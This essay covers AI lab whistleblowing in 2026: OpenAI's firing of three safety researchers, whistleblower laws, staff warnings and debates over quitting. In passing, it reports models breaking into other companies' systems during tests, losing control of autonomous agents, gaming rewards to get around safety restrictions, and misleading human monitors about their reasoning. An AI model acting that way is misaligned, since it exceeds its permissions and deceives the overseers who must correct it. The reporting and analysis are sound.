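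Zvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have endorsed such modest recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. He thinks clear rules on contact with outsiders would be better evidence of its intentions. He also accepts that a company with good reasons for a dismissal may have legal and ethical grounds for keeping them private. After Aschenbrenner described his conversation with the company, OpenAI had a practical reason to give less detail the next time.

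By the tests above, the evidence is incomplete and points both ways. OpenAI dismissed three outspoken people at the same time, gave some of them only spoken reasons, and has not publicly identified any document they leaked. But a real news story had prompted the investigation, and OpenAI had tolerated sharp public criticism for some time. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that it let him say so. The disappearing messages might have cleared the researchers or confirmed the company's suspicions. The security team also questioned other employees, and to judge the dismissals an outsider would need to know what those people had done and whether they kept their jobs.

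Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is true, because employees still cannot tell which of the three researchers' actions were forbidden. In Granovetter's terms, this uncertainty raises everyone's threshold for joining collective action.

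The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with METR. OpenAI had not done so by later in October, when it said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood staff assessed its safety systems from inside. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

### What lawmakers did

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said on the day of the first report that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.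 They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November.

Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI left this out when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

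A letter from members of the House minority does not oblige a company to answer. Committees controlled by the majority can issue subpoenas, and Democrats will have that power from January 2027, so they may then subpoena OpenAI for answers to Casar's questions.

Nolan argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) that the dismissals show that labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That partly changed in November, when California sued OpenAI over its safety practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wrote in its complaint that OpenAI's tests had led to a loss of control over autonomous agents on more than 80 occasions, a figure that the company itself had given to the state's lawyers. The state's claims concern unsafe testing and misleading statements,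 so a court could decide them without considering the dismissals. By early December no court or regulator had publicly ruled on why OpenAI dismissed the three.

### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53, the narrower successor to SB 1047, has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher should qualify, but an engineer who only trains models probably does not. The law does not cover contractors.

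The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. She can report her concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Companies may not enforce contracts that prevent her from making such a report.

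SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who sues has to show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. Balesni's discussions with a senior executive might count as a report if his warning was specific enough, although a general proposal about model design may not count. If a court found that the discussions were a report and contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce evidence for its reasons, which it has so far declined to publish.

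Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about violations of federal law, security weaknesses, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It would also stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. Congress has not passed it, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

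For now, federal protection depends on what an employee reports. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November, for example, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 has protected staff who report that the company is defrauding investors. The Act could help a researcher who thought Anthropic had lied to shareholders about safety, but a dangerous model would not be fraud if the company had described it honestly.

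The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects workers, contractors and former staff who report breaches of certain EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. It also covers reports of conduct that is lawful but defeats the purpose of those laws. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee could report a lab that ignored one. Staff may go public if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public, or if the authorities fail to act on a report. In practice the directive helps people who work in Europe, and a researcher in San Francisco could hardly rely on it.

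British whistleblowing law, which dates from 1998, can protect workers even when no law has been broken. A worker qualifies if she reasonably believes that she is acting in the public interest and that her information tends to show that someone's health or safety is, or is likely to be, in danger. She gets protection fairly easily if she tells her employer or an official regulator. If she tells anyone else, she must meet more conditions, usually including that she has already raised the matter or reasonably fears punishment or a cover-up if she does. Compensation for being dismissed for whistleblowing has no upper limit.

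An English tribunal ruled in *Kraus v Penna* (2004) that "likely" means more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10% might therefore fail the test. She could argue that a 10% chance of disaster already puts people in danger, but no court has applied the law to a risk of this kind.

### Taking a dangerous plan to an outside evaluator

Suppose five employees of a California lab, three who work on safety and two training engineers, learn that the lab plans to train a model whose reasoning nobody can read. No statute forbids this. They agree that the design would make it much harder to notice a model escaping control, and together they send a written description of it to a nonprofit evaluator. The company finds out and fires all five.

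SB 53 probably would not protect the five employees. The two engineers are unlikely to be covered. The three safety researchers might show a catastrophic risk, although the company would argue that a design that is harder to monitor does not pose a specific danger. Even if the researchers won that argument, they had sent the description to a nonprofit, which the law does not list as a recipient. It does not list ordinary colleagues either, so it does not protect the discussions in which the five planned their message. They also could not rely much on labour law, because their concern was the public's safety and not their own working conditions.

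The company could also sue them for taking trade secrets. A 2016 federal law grants immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not cover disclosure to a nonprofit evaluator, and the five did not suspect a violation.

| Law | Does a danger count if the plan is lawful? | Can staff take it to the evaluator? |
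|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if it amounts to a specific danger of catastrophe | No |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | No |
| EU directive | Only if the plan defeats the purpose of EU rules | Only if the company has made the evaluator a reporting channel |
| UK law | Yes, if someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger | Yes if the company has authorised it; otherwise only under strict conditions |

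The three safety researchers would have been much safer if they had sent the same description to the attorney general and to a manager with authority over them. But they would have lost most of what they wanted, which was a quick judgement from people who understand how models are trained, because the attorney general's staff are lawyers and the manager may have approved the plan.

A company could name an evaluator in its own procedure for raising concerns. UK law would then treat a report to the evaluator as a report to the employer, and the EU directive lets companies use a third party in a similar way. In California, the procedure would make it difficult for the company to accuse staff who used it of breaking confidentiality rules.

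In 2024 the "right to warn" signers asked for a protected route to an independent organisation with the relevant expertise. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill provides one, but Anthropic has gone part of the way. In October 2026 it gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems and told employees that they should share information with them. It excluded some subjects that it thought had a high risk of leaking, including model architectures. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since a leaked architecture could help every competitor, but under that rule the five researchers could not have discussed their plan with METR.

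## Whether employees speak for the public interest

Lawmakers protect whistleblowers partly because employees often see wrongdoing long before the public or the government does, and LawAI makes the same argument for protecting AI company staff. The case for listening to lab employees rests on this claim and two others, that they understand the technology well enough to judge its dangers and that they speak against their own financial interest. Critics dispute all three claims. Some would add that even when staff give accurate warnings, they are not entitled to decide what a company does, because nobody elected them.

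### Jacob Coxon's warning

Coxon, a researcher who trained new models on huge amounts of data, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because he believed in its safety work, according to Financial Express (2026). On 8 September he quit the industry, writing on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to reach superintelligence first. Fortune (2026) reported that he also urged researchers at other labs to reconsider their work.

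Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS. Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right, and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not on track to have one. The company's own answer was milder. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Anthropic said it had always acknowledged the dangers as well as the benefits, and favoured legally enforceable ways for rival labs to coordinate, which was close to what Coxon had proposed.

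### What staff can see and judge

Staff see new models before anyone else. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared stronger than its best public one and that it did not plan to release. Outsiders knew about the model only because the company chose to disclose it.

But employees can also miss a lot. According to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, when the labs admitted their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, most of the intrusions were months old and the labs had not noticed them at the time.

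Being able to watch a model also does not make someone good at predicting what later models will do. Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. His work equips him to judge present models, but his worry about superintelligence is a forecast about systems nobody has built, and it depends on politics and business as well as machine learning. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic soon after Coxon, made a claim that is easier to check when he told Reuters there was "no way to oversee them at the scale at which we're training them".

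Hubinger's 10% is a guess, but even a risk ten times lower would be alarming, because few people would accept a 1% chance of human extinction from a commercial product. An outsider who rejects his figure needs a reason to think the true risk is far lower, and people who have never seen the models have less evidence than he does.

### Whether the warnings cost them anything

AI companies have described their own technology as a threat to humanity, which sceptics see as a way to make the products seem all-powerful (Fortune, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports a similar complaint that Dario Amodei exaggerates the risks to help Anthropic's business. An employee with shares could also benefit from exaggerating the risks. In September, while researchers and chief executives were warning of catastrophe, OpenAI was considering a funding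 round that would double its valuation, so the warnings did not obviously make shareholders poorer.

Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He wrote that senior people toned down their language for the press and expressed more fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His conduct supports him. Alberto notes in *The Singularity Paradox* that Coxon left shortly before he might have become rich, and Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo gave up most of his family's wealth so that he could criticise OpenAI freely. By contrast, employees who sign a statement that their chief executive has also signed give up very little.

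A warning is also more persuasive when it goes against the company's interests. Claiming that a model is extraordinarily powerful could help sell it, but admitting that the company has no plan for controlling the model's successors is poor advertising and invites regulation. Hubinger's second remark is therefore more persuasive than his percentage.

Another objection is that these people chose to work at the labs. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira interviewed Holly Elmore, the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, who said, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." She is accusing them of hypocrisy, but a hypocrite's warning can still be true. An employee's choice of lab does affect how informative their warning is, though. Anthropic has long attracted people who were already worried about AI, so their alarm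 is less surprising than the same alarm from someone who joined Meta to build better products.

### How many colleagues agree

In March 2024, before Coxon's resignation, TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* described similar concerns in a US government-commissioned report. But there is still no good measure of how widespread these concerns are.

Reporters for a New York Times article, carried by The Irish Times in September 2026, spoke to a dozen employees of several labs. The article also quoted people who had spoken publicly that week, including Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said AI companies needed to "slow down", and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who was "worried that AI will kill us all".

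In late November, Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, was teaching advanced models to cheat for the reward and get around safety restrictions, and that the most advanced models gave misleading explanations of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. Some thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, "many employees" believed the unreleased models were too powerful to release safely, but Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* attributes serious doubts only to "some employees".

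Two dozen people would be about 0.2% of the two companies' combined staff, and some may not have been employees. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios did not name the employees, so readers cannot tell whether they work on safety, sales or training. A reporter who hears the same account from that many people can still be fairly sure that the argument is taking place and what it is about. The companies' replies also support parts of the story. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

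The number of employees on each side is much harder to establish, because those who want training to stop have more reason to call a reporter. Suppose 20% of a lab's staff hold that view and are five times as likely as their colleagues to volunteer for an interview. About 56% of the volunteers would then want training to stop, so a minority view would look like the majority view. Video testimonies, such as those gathered by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, may be skewed in the same way because the people in them also volunteered.

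But fear can also keep employees quiet, so their silence may not mean they are content. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to the labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports from interviews that many insiders do not know, understand or trust their employers' internal reporting systems. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, has documented six cases in which insiders raised concerns under their own names and 16 in which they did so anonymously.

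AIWI and Coventry University have designed the most systematic survey of lab staff so far. Any employee of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI or xAI can answer online. According to AIWI, the survey does not record IP addresses, and respondents need not name their employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through channels it can verify, asks trivia questions that only insiders are likely to answer correctly, and removes contradictory responses.

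These precautions may reassure frightened employees, but they also make it difficult to correct for differences in response rates between companies or teams. The respondents are also volunteers. The survey is about what stops people from raising concerns, not whether their company should pause, so its results will not settle how many staff agree with Coxon. A lab could find out fairly easily by letting an outside pollster question a random sample of its staff in confidence and publish the results. No lab is publicly known to have done this.

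### Authority without an election

Employees who describe what a model did in testing are acting as witnesses and do not need a public mandate. Nor did the staff who asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, since they left the decision to him. The objection that nobody elected these employees is stronger when they get their way because they are hard to replace, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they threatened to quit and overrode the directors who were meant to oversee the company. The same objection would apply to a pact between researchers at two labs not to build a certain kind of model.

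Staff can reply that their managers are also unelected. Amodei told CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making these decisions. The public also seems reluctant to leave them to the industry. When Just Capital asked 1,000 American adults in August 2026 who should oversee AI, 18% chose an industry coalition and another 11% chose an association of industry leaders supervised by Congress.

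This reply works well against executives who want to release a risky model, because a staff veto leaves the public free to decide later. It works less well when the request comes from an elected government. The Pentagon answers to an elected president, who has called the alarm about AI a "hoax". Google's petitioners could still say that a company is free to turn down a contract, but they could not claim to speak for the electorate.

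Staff may also sincerely want things that the public would reject. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an Axios report that many people at Anthropic think humans should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. The evidence is shaky, because the report relied on unnamed sources describing criticism by "top AI executives", which Zvi takes to mean largely OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, denied any such consensus. If even a sizeable minority of a lab's staff held this view, that would be a good reason to judge their technical warnings separately from their plans for society.

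### Loss of control or military use

Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind in October, thinks talk of rogue AI is a distraction. She told Democracy Now! that the danger was "a specific human choice" to deploy AI systems without regulation or red lines. HR NEWS reports that she believes attention to rogue models lets executives avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now. Hubinger and Coxon, by contrast, fear a future system that escapes everyone's control, including that of well-meaning people.

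Concerns about the pace of AI development and about its military use lead to different demands. A pause in training would not stop the Pentagon from using Gemini, and a lab could develop its next model just as fast without military contracts. The two groups of employees may also want different things from the government. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to help slow AI development, while staff who oppose military work don't want their labs to have it as a customer.

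Staff disagree about military work. Liguori told The Intercept that it was much more contested inside DeepMind than mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, where she saw broad support for Anthropic's limits. She said many colleagues accepted that the West had to defend itself against Russia and China. That belief also makes people reluctant to slow AI development, so opponents of military work and advocates of a slowdown both have to address it.

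Employees who fear loss of control and those who object to killing without human judgement can act together on demands they share. Both have reason to oppose letting an unreliable model choose targets, and both need protection from retaliation and outside evaluators who can see what a company is doing. Liguori herself signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Alex Turner, who resigned from DeepMind over the Pentagon agreement, was an alignment researcher. A joint campaign would probably hold together over a short list of such demands but split if it had to choose between stopping all training and stopping all military sales.

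### Quit or stay

Scott Alexander coined the term SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", to describe a position he opposes. In "Against SURA", a post on the forum LessWrong, he defines it as the belief that companies, countries and individuals who take the danger seriously must stop even if everyone else carries on. Under this view, lab employees must quit, whatever their role and even if they think their employer is better than its rivals.

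In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi summarises Alexander's argument. Alexander supports a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore thinks much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C, in which the race continues and people inside the labs try to make the models safe. If the most worried employees resign, Plan C gets worse. Zvi thinks Alexander's strongest point is that Plan A will probably fail. He accepts that Plan C would suffer if every worried employee left, but doubts that a few more resignations would do harm, and thinks they obviously help to raise the alarm.

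They also disagree about how hard the technical problem is. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would succeed at least 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months. If he is right, staying to improve Plan C would achieve little.

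The other crux is who takes the vacant post.

| What happens after the resignation | If she made models more capable | If she worked on safety |
|---|---|---|
| The lab hires someone as able but less worried | Progress barely slows, and the lab loses a critic | The work continues, perhaps with less independence |
| The lab cannot find an equal | Progress slows | Safety work shrinks while training continues |
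| A rival hires her | Progress moves to the rival | Safety work moves to the rival |

Suppose a researcher who trains models quits when she would otherwise have stayed for three more years. If her lab takes three months to replace her, and the replacement does 90% as much work, the lab loses only about 18% of the work she would have done. If the replacement comes from a competitor, the competitor then has a vacancy too, so the industry as a whole loses more when skilled people are scarce.

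People who advise staying must assume that the labs can easily replace a worried employee's skills but not her concern. This is in tension with Alexander's case for organising, which depends on top researchers being nearly irreplaceable. He could answer that a lab can replace one researcher who resigns but not a dozen at once. But that answer depends on employees who stay acting together, and so far few have.

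The case for quitting holds only if the employee would be hard to replace, or if quitting would raise an alarm that does more good than the employee could have done inside. Some people reject the premise that safety staff do valuable work. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most safety work at the labs enables or excuses further scaling without addressing the hard problems, and that pressure inside a lab distorts its employees' judgement. On this view, it hardly matters who takes the job. Alberto adds that people founded OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI partly to stop an earlier lab from winning, so the belief that someone worse would otherwise win has itself created competitors.

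Coxon's resignation is a stronger argument for quitting than most would be. He worked on making models more capable, so his departure did not reduce Anthropic's safety research, and he did not take his skills to a rival. Reuters called his resignation the turning point in ten days that ended with the heads of several labs calling for a slowdown. But OpenAI had released Astra five days earlier and admitted that it was struggling to monitor its models, and the Hugging Face break-in was also recent. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February, warning that the "world is in peril", no comparable response followed.

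KEYT describes Coxon as relatively junior and reports that his post gained attention after Hubinger, a more senior colleague, backed it. The episode may therefore have depended on a colleague who stayed and was willing to confirm what Coxon said, as well as on his departure. A commenter on the LessWrong post *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* thinks Coxon must have found an interested journalist in advance and timed his announcement to the article, and doubts that someone who quit on impulse would get the same coverage.

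In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Buteau and Bagiński ask more people to do what Hubinger did and go further. They argue that staff who joined a lab to reduce the risk, and who would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence to the current race, should say so publicly. Others who share the worry think a ban is politically infeasible and would rather use their credibility to support measures that might pass.

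Organisers who spoke to Alexander refer people thinking of leaving to Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers confidential legal advice. On Astral Codex Ten, he mentions the option of threatening to quit unless the company grants a particular request. A researcher who does this keeps her job if the company agrees, and if it refuses, she can leave with a specific complaint that a journalist can check.
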